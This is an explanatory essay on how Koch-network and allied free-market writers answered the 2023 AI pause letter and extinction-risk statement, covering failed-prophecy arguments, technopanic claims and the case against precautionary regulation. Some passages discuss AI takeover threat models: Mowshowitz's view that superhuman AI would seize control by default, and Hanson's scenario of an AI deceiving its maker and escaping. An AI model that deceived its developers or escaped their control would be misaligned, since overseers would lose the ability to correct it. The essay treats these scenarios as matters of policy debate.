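# How Koch-network think tanks answered the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

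## The two statements of 2023 and the organisations that answered them

In spring 2023 two American nonprofits published short warnings about artificial intelligence. In March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

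Free-market and libertarian writers were among the earliest to object. Several worked at think tanks and university centres that the American industrialist Charles Koch, his family or his foundations had founded or funded. These organisations are often called the Koch network, a label that refers to their funding and history rather than a chain of command. The writers differed in what they objected to and how strongly.

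### The pause letter

The main request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI labs immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

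Other AI research could continue. The institute wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance. It also wanted policymakers to speed up regulation in the meantime, with dedicated AI authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

Besides the six-month pause, the letter sets a condition that has no end date. It says developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that the greater a system's potential effects, the more confidence they need. Much of the later dispute is about this condition.

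Critics saw the pause letter as an example of the precautionary principle, the rule that a technology should be held back until someone has shown it to be safe. Most of them preferred permissionless innovation, under which people may build and release a technology freely and the law deals with harms as they appear. Later Cato Institute testimony on the Biden administration's AI executive order draws the same contrast between a "precautionary and permissioned" approach and the light touch that the United States had usually taken with new technology. The label fits the letter fairly well, since developers would have to show that their systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter does not require a system to have no bad effects at all, though some opponents read it that way.

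Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter contained no definition of a model's "power" and no explanation of how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It added that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

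Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused groups. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March, but the press began covering it on 29 March, when Kahn counted more than 1,100 names. Some were false because the text had leaked onto social media before the institute was ready to verify signatures. By mid-May opponents were citing about 30,000 signatories, and the count had risen only to 31,810 by August 2026.

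### The extinction statement

Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* affirm that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Meyer (2023) remarked on its brevity when he compared it with the March letter in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

Few people at the leading AI labs had signed the pause letter, but several of their leaders signed the extinction-risk statement. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatures, including those of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio had also signed, but Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared a Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) with them for work on neural networks, had not.

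The center said its one-sentence statement was meant to open up discussion, since people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many others shared that concern. The statement proposes no pause, no law and no agency. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that this was deliberate because a menu of thirty interventions would have diluted the message. Hendrycks went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he called for guardrails, new institutions and an international effort equal to the one against nuclear war, but the signatories had endorsed only the statement.

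Writers on both sides often used a broader term, existential risk, which means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. The loss of control over civilisation mentioned in the pause letter could be an existential risk even if everyone survived.

### The organisations and what they published

*Reason* is a libertarian magazine published by the Reason Foundation, where Charles Koch's late brother David was a trustee. Its science correspondent, Ronald Bailey, answered the pause letter within a day of the first press reports. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, Bailey (2023) called the proposal a bad idea that would not work anyway. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the July issue, Bailey (2023) based his case on the poor record of past doomsayers.

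The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington that Charles Koch co-founded in the 1970s. The Mercatus Center is a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation has given Mercatus millions of dollars, according to *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, an article on DeSmog, a news site critical of the fossil-fuel industry. The article gives no dates or yearly amounts.

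There is little record of the Cato Institute or Mercatus replying directly to the two statements in spring 2023. The nearest thing to a direct reply is a Cato podcast, *Can Congress Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, in which Jennifer Huddleston of Cato and Matt Mittelsteadt of Mercatus discussed what would be lost in any attempt to regulate AI. In a July interview with PYMNTS (2023), *Cato Institute: Policymakers Must Tread Carefully*, Huddleston urged policymakers to be careful, but she was discussing AI policy in general. Cato was more direct in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a new pause and Juan Londoño (2026) rejected it outright in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*. He blamed badly configured tests for the incidents at Anthropic and Meta that Sanders had cited, but granted that Sanders had a stronger case with a third, at OpenAI.

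The economist Tyler Cowen, who heads Mercatus, is a well-known voice in this debate, but he wrote as a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (Cowen, 2023) opposed the pause on 3 April, and *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong* challenged the Center for AI Safety two months later. The author's note on a newspaper reprint of the June column mentions his professorship and blog but not Mercatus. Both columns are better read as Cowen's own views than as a position of the center.

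The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published the most in response. Its main author on AI was Adam Thierer, who had spent years at Mercatus before joining. R Street belongs with the others because of its arguments and personnel, not because of any Koch grant. Thierer wrote *Stop the AI Pause* with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution. R Street published it, as did AEI on 6 April 2023. They argued that existing law could manage most of the risks and that a halt would delay medical advances and help China. A day later, in the Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), Thierer called the reaction to AI a "technopanic", his word for public and political alarm out of proportion to the evidence, and said it was growing faster than any he had covered in 31 years.

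The Center for Growth and Opportunity, at Utah State University, opened in 2017 with support from the Charles Koch Foundation. It responded with one opinion article. *Pausing AI development would be a mistake* (2023) argued that Congress should instead pause its own work on AI legislation for at least a year. According to a note beneath the article, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the center or the university.

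The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy group, also discussed the letter in *Common Sense on AI* (2023). DeSmog lists the Koch-backed Stand Together Trust among the foundation's supporters, again without giving a sum.

### Which response answered which document

The critics also objected to two proposals made that May. On 16 May Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the country needed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler 2023). On 22 May he and two colleagues proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency in a post on governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

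| Date in 2023 | Event or response | Document or proposal answered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter (press coverage from 29 March) | |
| 30 March | Bailey in *Reason* | Pause letter |
| 3 April | Cowen for Bloomberg | Pause letter |
| 6 April | Orrell, Thierer and Meserole for AEI and R Street Institute | Pause letter |
| 7 April | Thierer on the Technology Liberation Front blog | Pause letter |
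| 16 May | Altman's Senate testimony | |
| Mid-May | Center for Growth and Opportunity | Pause letter and Altman's testimony |
| 21 May | Foundation for American Innovation | Pause letter |
| 22 May | OpenAI's post on superintelligence | |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | |
| 3 June | Cowen (date of a newspaper reprint) | Extinction statement |
| 22 June | Bailey in *Reason*, July issue | Pause letter |
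| 11 July | Huddleston, interviewed by PYMNTS | AI regulation in general |

Only Cowen's June column replies directly to the extinction statement. Bailey's second article appeared online three weeks after that statement but still argued against the pause. The R Street Institute's response to the Senate hearing, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, was about licensing, a requirement to get a government agency's approval before building or releasing a model.

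In July 2022 Thierer posted a draft chapter under almost the same title as his long study of existential risk, which he announced on 7 April 2023 for publication in late May or early June. He had therefore worked out much of his case before either statement existed.

The objection that nobody could enforce a six-month halt applies to the pause letter but not to the extinction-risk statement, which does not ask for a halt. The claim that fears of catastrophe are overblown applies to both documents, even if its author was answering only one of them.

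### Koch interests in AI after 2023

The network's political arm later lobbied for faster AI development. Citing policy documents and comments to federal agencies, DeSmog reported that Americans for Prosperity, the activist group Koch created, wrote to the Trump administration in March 2025 as officials were drafting a national AI Action Plan. The group's analysts objected to more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI, which they described as "couched in fear of the technology", and asked for looser rules on energy supply to data centres. Dean Ball, a former Mercatus fellow, helped draft the plan from inside the White House. When the plan came out in July, the White House published praise from Americans for Prosperity on its website.

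Koch's businesses also now stand to gain from the policy that the network's writers recommended in 2023. Koch, Inc. announced in October 2025 that its real-estate arm was moving into data-centre construction, in cities such as Chicago, Kansas City and Atlanta, and it had been a partner of the AI software firm C3 AI since 2020. DeSmog presents all this as part of a campaign for fossil fuels, which would power many of the new data centres. Neither Koch, Inc. nor Americans for Prosperity answered DeSmog's request for comment. The lobbying and the data centres came two years after the 2023 articles, so they are weak evidence about why anyone wrote them.

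### What funding can and cannot show

A grant is evidence that a donor liked an organisation's work, and grants help determine which opinions have full-time advocates in Washington. A grant does not show that the donor dictated an argument, and it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. People with no evident Koch connection also raised the same objections.

The Center for Data Innovation responded before any of the writers in the table, publishing *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023) on 29 March through its parent, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Daniel Castro, the center's director, argued that a pause would give China an advantage. ITIF's *AI’s Great “Pause” Debate* (2023) carries his remarks in a press report that describes ITIF as industry-funded. Brookings, a centrist think tank, published the commentary *The problems with a moratorium on training large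 AI systems* in addition to Meserole's joint essay. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium a terrible idea on the day the news broke.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had set up the AI commission on which Orrell, Thierer and Meserole all served. The commission's report was enthusiastic about the technology, but it came out earlier in March than the letter, so it was not a reply.

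Some critics, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, objected to the letter without defending permissionless innovation. Bender and Narayanan told their Twitter followers that the letter fed the hype around AI and drew attention away from harms already under way.

The groups behind the two statements had wealthy backers of their own. A reader comment on *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) quoted a Forbes article that cited Reuters in naming the Musk Foundation as the Future of Life Institute's primary funder. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given the institute a very large sum in 2021. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, and another report quoted in the same discussion said he had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter's date. The Center for AI Safety drew much of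 its money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

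## Arguments against doomerism: failed prophecies, fear of change and political backlash

The critics based most of their case against doomerism, the belief that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, on history and observations of how people and governments behave. Except for Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, they said little about whether or how an AI system might escape human control. Their arguments mainly concern how much to trust a warning before examining its details.

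### The record of failed prophecies

In the July 2023 issue of *Reason*, Bailey began with four forecasts. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told *Playboy* that nuclear war might well wipe out humanity before the end of the century, and put the odds at about three to one against survival. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 percent of animal species to die out before 2000. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022 and that war, starvation and possibly human extinction would follow.

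Bailey's first version of the argument, published on 30 March, also listed failed forecasts that were not apocalyptic: Moon colonies in the 1970s, nuclear power generating most of the world's electricity, mass unemployment from microelectronics, and 10 million driverless cars on the roads. From all these failures he concluded that people are terrible at foresight, especially about the apocalypse, and that fears about AI should be treated with skepticism. Under the pause letter's terms, developers would have to be confident of good effects before they build. Bailey wrote that this amounts to demanding "nearly perfect foresight", which nobody has.

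The objection to the letter's condition is the stronger half, and at least one supporter of the letter accepted much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at length about AI risk, was glad the letter existed, but in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* he worried that its burden of proof was close to a ban in practice. He said he would have asked only for certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk.

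The inference from failed prophecies is weaker. Bailey picked the examples and gave no count of the warnings that proved right, so his list does not show how often such warnings fail. Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, recalled a recent warning that proved right. Early in the Covid outbreak, doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans, but it could. The Campbell example is also shaky. Bailey wrote in his March article that oil had failed to peak in 2006, but in his July article he put the predicted peak around 2022, only a year before he declared the forecast a failure.

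Humanity's survival to the year 2000 weakens Russell's forecast a good deal but does not refute it, because odds of three to one against survival still leave a 25 percent chance of surviving. Suppose a reader in 1963 thought that Russell's figure and a 99 percent chance of survival were equally likely to be correct. Reaching 2000 should have cut that reader's confidence in Russell's figure from 50 percent to about 20 percent (0.25 divided by the sum of 0.25 and 0.99).

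Even that calculation may be too hard on Russell. A correct forecast of extinction would leave nobody to record it or do the calculation, so every list of past extinction forecasts contains only failures, however dangerous the period was. This defense does not apply to Ehrlich or Ripley, who were wrong about a famine and a collapse of animal life that plenty of people would have survived to record.

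Bailey could answer that humanity has survived every technology so far, which makes the starting odds of extinction very low. Alexander replied that the odds depend on which history one counts. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, and none has killed everyone. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times and wiped it out each time. Neither history is obviously a better comparison for AI, and Bailey gave no reason for preferring the first.

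Poor forecasting also weakens reassurances about AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting contests) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

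Todd scored forecasts of capabilities and revenue, not catastrophes, so his results do not prove the doomers right. But the forecasters mostly erred in the same direction, which weakens the argument that bad forecasting is a reason to worry less.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Three days before Bailey's first article, Cowen had drawn a broader conclusion from the same premise in a blog post that The Free Press later reprinted. Cowen (2023) argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil-fuel era had any real idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including doom, is unlikely. He also suspected that arguing at length makes people more pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than how a whole society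 will hold together after a great change.

Cowen argued that Americans' decades of physical safety and slow technological change were ending with or without AI, so holding AI back would not preserve them. Going ahead would at least bring benefits, he thought, including help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. He did not say that AI was safe, and he supported work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He had funded some of that work himself.

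Alexander called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Killing everyone might be one item on a list of a hundred things the aliens could want, but that would not make the danger 1 percent, because the items are not equally likely and anyone can make the list longer. Alexander estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and complained that Cowen had given no number.

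Alexander is right about the counting, but his own rule of giving any statement a 50 percent chance under total ignorance has a similar flaw. "The aliens are hostile" and "the aliens are missionaries" cannot both get 50 percent if there are a dozen other possibilities.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, Mowshowitz disputed the idea that doom is one narrow scenario among many. He shared Cowen's enthusiasm for almost every other technology, and for AI at the level of GPT-4. But he expected that anything smarter and faster than people, and easy to copy, would take control of the future by default, because someone would give it an ambitious goal and control helps with nearly any goal. On this view, the details hardly matter, and good outcomes are the ones that require several things to go right. Cowen also claimed that the plunge into AI was unavoidable. Mowshowitz replied that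 if everyone had to board an unreliable plane eventually, he would first work on air safety.

Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree about whether AI would turn out badly "by default". If Mowshowitz is right that it would, most of the futures that nobody can predict are bad, so Cowen's agnosticism is no reason to worry less. Mowshowitz only sketched his reasons in this reply and left out the detailed case for why control would fail.

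Others took positions in between. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner rejected both an indefinite shutdown and full speed ahead, and proposed a crash programme on alignment modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American push for Covid vaccines. He also opposed the pause letter. According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner feared that a call to stop in 2023 would be a false alarm that weakened later warnings.

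Katherine Mangu-Ward, the editor in chief of *Reason*, was more agnostic than Bailey. In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Mangu-Ward (2024) wrote that she did not know whether AI would bring a four-hour working week or wreck the economy and turn everyone into grey goo, and that "No one else knows either." If the best technologists could not see the way forward, she saw no reason to expect politicians to see it first. Alexander's criticism does not apply to this position, because Mangu-Ward never infers that the danger is small. She took some comfort in how leading AI developers seemed to spend most of their time asking whether they should build the technology, but asking is not much of a safeguard if nobody knows the answer.

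### Hanson's "future fear"

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson tried to explain why so many people were afraid of AI. Over four decades among futurists and their audiences, he had found that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, and then they recoil. He argued that progress usually survives this reaction because people believe such futures are science fiction. ChatGPT had undone that belief by letting everyone see a future in which machines fill many important roles.

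Hanson then argued that the human future was never going to be "aligned" anyway, and gave three assumptions.

- Human culture is very flexible.
- Cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
- That pace is likely to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three hold, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, and if change comes fast enough, they will live alongside us and be more powerful than we are. Hanson thought people who accept that prospect for human descendants have little reason to panic about artificial ones. When he made this argument to his followers, most said human descendants would still share far more of our values than artificial ones would, but he found they could not explain why.

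A reader replied under the post that they and their friends welcomed new technology in general and feared only superhuman AI. Mowshowitz fits that description too. Hanson may well be right about the general public, but explaining why people are afraid does not settle whether the danger is real. His comparison with human descendants does not reduce the risk from AI either. If descendants with strange values could threaten people alive today, that is a second thing to worry about, and Hanson acknowledged that rapid cultural change might leave older generations in trouble.

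Hanson's main reason for optimism concerns economic growth, and he had restated it before the pause letter appeared. The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years. Based on earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as those that came with farming and then industry, he expects another in the next few centuries, probably driven by AI. The change would take about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. (Doubling every three months would increase output sixteenfold in a year.) Many competing firms would run many AI systems, each small compared with the whole. Some systems would serve their owners badly, much as self-serving managers do now, but Hanson thinks humans could bear two or four times today's losses from such failures and still grow rich.

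Hanson rejects "foom", the scenario in which a single AI system improves itself so fast that it overpowers the rest of the world. For this to happen, one project would have to find an enormously potent innovation and keep rivals from copying it. The system would also have to become an agent with its own plans and with goals far from its owners', and the owners' tests would have to miss the change. He puts the chance of all this well below 1 percent. He points out that nearly all past innovations were tiny compared with the world economy, and that even farming and industry lifted large regions together.

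This is a better argument than a list of failed prophecies because it gives a reason to expect one kind of future over another. But three earlier transitions, none of which involved anything more intelligent than people, are weak support for a probability below 1 percent.

*Reason* had Robin Hanson debate Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute. The announcement, *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*, described Hanson's main worry as "future fear". The recording's page, *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, lists Tallinn as supporting a pause and Hanson as opposing it.

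In other interviews that spring, Tallinn made the same case. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that the labs talked sensibly about coordination and care but always left out when it would start. In *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, Chace reports that Tallinn called the labs' competition a suicide race. The piece also gives the argument that anyone unsure when superintelligence will arrive should be open to a delay. That depends on how much harm a delay would do, and Hanson thinks it could do a great deal, because societies that stop one frightening change may go on to stop the next. His example is nuclear energy. He says the public glimpsed it fifty years ago and "basically voted no".

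### Technopanic and the Brookings panel

Thierer's theory is about how the press and politics amplify the individual fears that Hanson describes. He set out his idea of a technopanic in a 2013 law-review article and applied it to AI in 2024 with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group.

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) begin their account in June 2022, when a Google engineer declared one of the company's language models sentient. They then turn to a February 2023 *New York Times* column about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The two open letters followed that spring, and in June *Time* ran the cover line "THE END OF HUMANITY". The three argue that each outlet had a reason to outdo the last, and that as a result existential risk gets most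 of the attention, other risks get little, and frightened policymakers turn to rules that stifle useful inventions.

They list signs of panic in writing: quasi-religious talk of godlike powers and end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no mention of trade-offs. Their clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. They concede that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly.

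The account of the press is persuasive. The telltale signs are less useful, because their presence or absence does not show whether a warning is true. The extinction statement contains no film references and no calls for control. Anyone who calls a reaction a panic must first show that the danger is smaller than people think, and cannot do that with the history of headlines. In one of the supposedly extreme passages, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute says that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it was competent and had the wrong goals. A reply needs to address this claim about how AI might work.

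Thierer had a chance to give one in September 2023, when he and Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety sat on the same online panel. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Hendrycks sorted the risks into malicious use, accidents, competitive pressure and "rogue" systems with goals of their own. He was more worried about malicious use and competition over the next few years than about accidents or rogue AI. He described companies that would like to be more careful but could not risk falling behind, and an economy that handed one decision after another to AI until people had only nominal control. This would not require a machine to scheme or a single system to leap ahead of the rest, so Hanson's objection to foom does not apply to it.

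Thierer spoke mostly about the proposed remedies. He said AI policy was turning into an "all-out war on computation", with proposals for licensing, chip tracking, surveillance of scientists and limits on open-source models. He considered global controls of that kind a real existential risk, unlike the hypothetical one they were supposed to prevent. He doubted that other countries would go along with them. China had 227 of the world's 500 leading supercomputers to America's 118, and the United Arab Emirates had just released an open model more than twice the size of Meta's. He told the audience to focus on real-world harms rather than things from "sci-fi novels and motion pictures".

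Hendrycks replied that the supercomputer counts were presumably of machines built on ordinary processors, while AI training needs graphics chips, a market American companies dominate. He therefore thought controlling the chip supply was workable. He added that engineered pandemics or attacks on infrastructure would hurt every country, so there was room for agreement and nobody should assume the worst at the outset.

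Thierer said in his closing remarks that no technology in history had received more study before its release. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on the panel, had just said nearly the opposite, calling AI the first technology that university labs could neither reproduce nor test.

The two men barely argued about how likely a catastrophe was. Thierer's science-fiction remark could apply to rogue AI, which Hendrycks had ranked lower, but hardly to bioweapons or companies cutting corners. Thierer's talk of totalitarian controls also comes close to the threat inflation he criticises in others. Eight months later, the technopanic paper listed Hendrycks among its examples of extreme rhetoric, for an essay arguing that competition among AI systems would favour selfish ones.

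### Cowen's reply to the extinction statement

Cowen's June column on the extinction statement was mostly about politics. He said in passing that he did not think AI was on course to cause extinction, but gave no reasons. He gave some thin ones in his March post, but he also recommends radical agnosticism, which weakens his grounds for disbelieving one particular outcome.

Cowen's first complaint was about the word "extinction". He predicted that the more people used it, the more likely the national security establishment, whose priority is to defeat foreign adversaries, was to take charge of AI and push aside officials at ordinary regulatory agencies. Security advisers would hear that AI could be immensely powerful and insist that American systems stay ahead, so the warning would speed up AI research. Cowen did not mind this result because he favoured American dominance, but he was telling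 the signatories that they would.

The rest of the column dealt with how the statement would look to outsiders.

- Many signers were building the technology, and the public would ask why they did not just stop. Cowen thought they had a fair answer, that someone less responsible would take over, but "if you are explaining, you are losing".
- The best-known names came from the West Coast, with clusters in Toronto and Britain and hardly anyone from the Midwest or the South. A congressional aide would wonder where the community bankers and car dealers were, and might take the whole thing for a left-wing project, which Cowen did not think it was.
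- There was no policy paper. Scientists who saw an asteroid coming would have specific advice on how to deflect it.
- Pandemics and nuclear war were poor company. The United States was still unprepared for the next pandemic after more than a million deaths, and nuclear war was not a major political issue.

These arguments do not address whether AI could cause extinction, and Cowen did not claim that they did. The center had an answer to the complaint about missing proposals, since Hendrycks had left them out on purpose. Mowshowitz had already replied to a similar complaint from Cowen about the pause letter, comparing it to refusing to call for a ceasefire until both sides had settled their future trade agreements.

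Cowen expected the statement to produce more backlash than assent, but it got more official support than he foresaw. At the Brookings panel, fifteen weeks after the statement's release, Hendrycks reported that the president of the European Commission had read it aloud the day before. Representative Ted Lieu, who also spoke there, had signed it, although as a Democrat from California he also fits Cowen's point about geography. The statement also drew backlash, including the technopanic paper.

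The prediction about national security partly came true. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan favoured speed, and in October 2026 the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, as the Washington Examiner (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But ordinary regulators are still at work, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that month that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

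Although the federal government has sped up AI development, it halted Anthropic's Claude Fable model in June 2026. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira called the rationale "boneheaded" but welcomed the ban as proof that a government can pause AI. Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, to the public in November.

It is less clear that the word "extinction" caused any of this. Rivalry with China was reason enough for American officials to want to develop AI quickly, and Cowen had made that argument in March 2023, two months before the extinction-risk statement came out.

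## Arguments against precautionary regulation: trial and error, lost benefits and licensing

The critics' economic case assumes that people make technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. If that is right, a rule that delays systems until their makers are confident in them also keeps the makers from getting the experience they need to become confident. This argument does not depend on catastrophe being unlikely.

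### Learning from weaker systems

In March 2023, Bailey complained that the pause letter's proposal required near-perfect foresight. As an alternative, he pointed to OpenAI's plan to release less powerful versions of its technology first and learn from what went wrong, which would avoid having only one chance to get it right. He called this the usual way humans gain new knowledge. He thought a moratorium would certainly delay the benefits of new systems and doubted that it would make them safer.

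Thierer had described the mechanism a year earlier, in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He argued that rules imposed in advance raise the cost of entering a market and make investors nervous, so fewer people try new things and everyone learns less. The loss is easy to miss because it consists of inventions that nobody makes. A later article in Reason cited the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 argument that making new things harder to try also leaves old dangers in place. The article's examples for AI were faster drug development, self-driving cars and safer materials.

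Thierer also quoted Bloomberg's editors, who called the letter's condition a formula for stagnation because nobody can be fully confident that a technology will have only good effects. According to the Technology Liberation Front post, the editors saw little harm in a brief, partial pause but feared it would grow into a general opposition to progress.

*Reason* ran a debate on AI regulation in its May 2023 issue. Bailey argued for regulation, but only for a ban on real-time facial recognition by government agents. Hanson took the other side and gave four reasons not to regulate AI systems more strictly than people who do similar work.

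- AI is software, which governments mostly leave alone unless it controls something dangerous, such as a plane or a bank.
- Companies test and monitor software more closely than most products, because doing so is cheap.
- Software that goes wrong mainly hurts the firm that sells it and the firm's customers, whereas regulation works best when it protects third parties.
- Regulators need a clear idea of how a thing typically fails, and hardly anyone knows how future AI will fail.

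Hanson's argument depends mostly on the last reason. He expected new kinds of failure and accepted that they might require new controls, but he saw no sense in designing those controls before anyone knew what needed controlling. This is an argument against detailed safety rules. It is weaker against outside audits and the tracking of computing power, which the pause letter also requested, because those are ways of finding out how systems fail.

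Hanson also considered an AI system that deceives its maker and escapes without first leaping ahead of every rival. He compared such an escape to a military coup, which is bad for the country where it happens but not especially bad for the rest of the world as long as there are many countries.

### Benefits that a pause would delay

Orrell, Thierer and Meserole gave the most concrete examples of the benefits that could be lost in "Stop the AI Pause". While serving on the Chamber of Commerce's commission, they had visited the Cleveland Clinic and learned about AI for detecting strokes, heart attacks and cancers early and about new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. They also expected AI to lower energy costs by making existing nuclear reactors more efficient and helping to control future fusion reactors.

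They proposed relying on existing law instead, arguing that civil rights and consumer protection law, product recalls, industry-specific rules and the courts all apply to algorithms, and that governments could add new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated" problems arose. In the version that the R Street Institute published, they also pointed to the voluntary risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had released that January.

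The medical examples don't apply well to the letter's proposed pause, since a hospital could have kept using and improving a stroke detector throughout it. The argument is stronger against the letter's open-ended condition, which could have delayed more powerful general-purpose systems for years.

In its May 2023 article, the Center for Growth and Opportunity stressed how little legislators knew about AI. Senators at Altman's hearing kept comparing it with social media, although self-driving vehicles, diagnostic tools and support chatbots have little in common with one another or with social media. Rules written with so little knowledge could be out of date within a month and would reflect the loudest voices in the debate. The article also listed ways AI already protected people. For example, machine learning had helped Google stop more than $2 billion in fraudulent and abusive transactions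 in a year.

The center thus treated ignorance as a reason for Congress to wait while companies went ahead, whereas supporters of the pause saw the same ignorance as a reason for the companies to wait. The two sides differ on whether a bad law or a bad AI system would be easier to correct, which the article does not discuss.

### Nuclear power, medicines and Golden Rice

The critics mostly cited nuclear power as evidence that precaution does harm. In May 2023 Bailey wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had regulated the industry "to near death", causing more deaths from pollution and accidents and more greenhouse gas emissions. *Radical Optionality*, a later essay on AI policy, estimates that cheap nuclear power could have prevented deaths from air pollution that likely number in the hundreds of thousands.

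Thierer used two other cases in an essay for Mercatus: Japan's retreat from nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He summarised the essay in Technology Liberation Front's *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019). James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, also used Golden Rice in *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper on AI policy. He cited estimates that regulation had delayed the crop by as much as ten years, with countless lives lost in poor countries.

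These cases show that caution can kill people, and anyone who proposes a pause has to address that. They are weaker evidence about how often it does, because the critics chose examples in which the feared harm was small or never came. One of their allies, chandsooran, gives a counterexample in *Cochrane's Law*, a post on the economist John Cochrane's argument against regulating AI early. The public worried about modified corn, chandsooran writes, but the biological danger that did need regulating was research that alters viruses.

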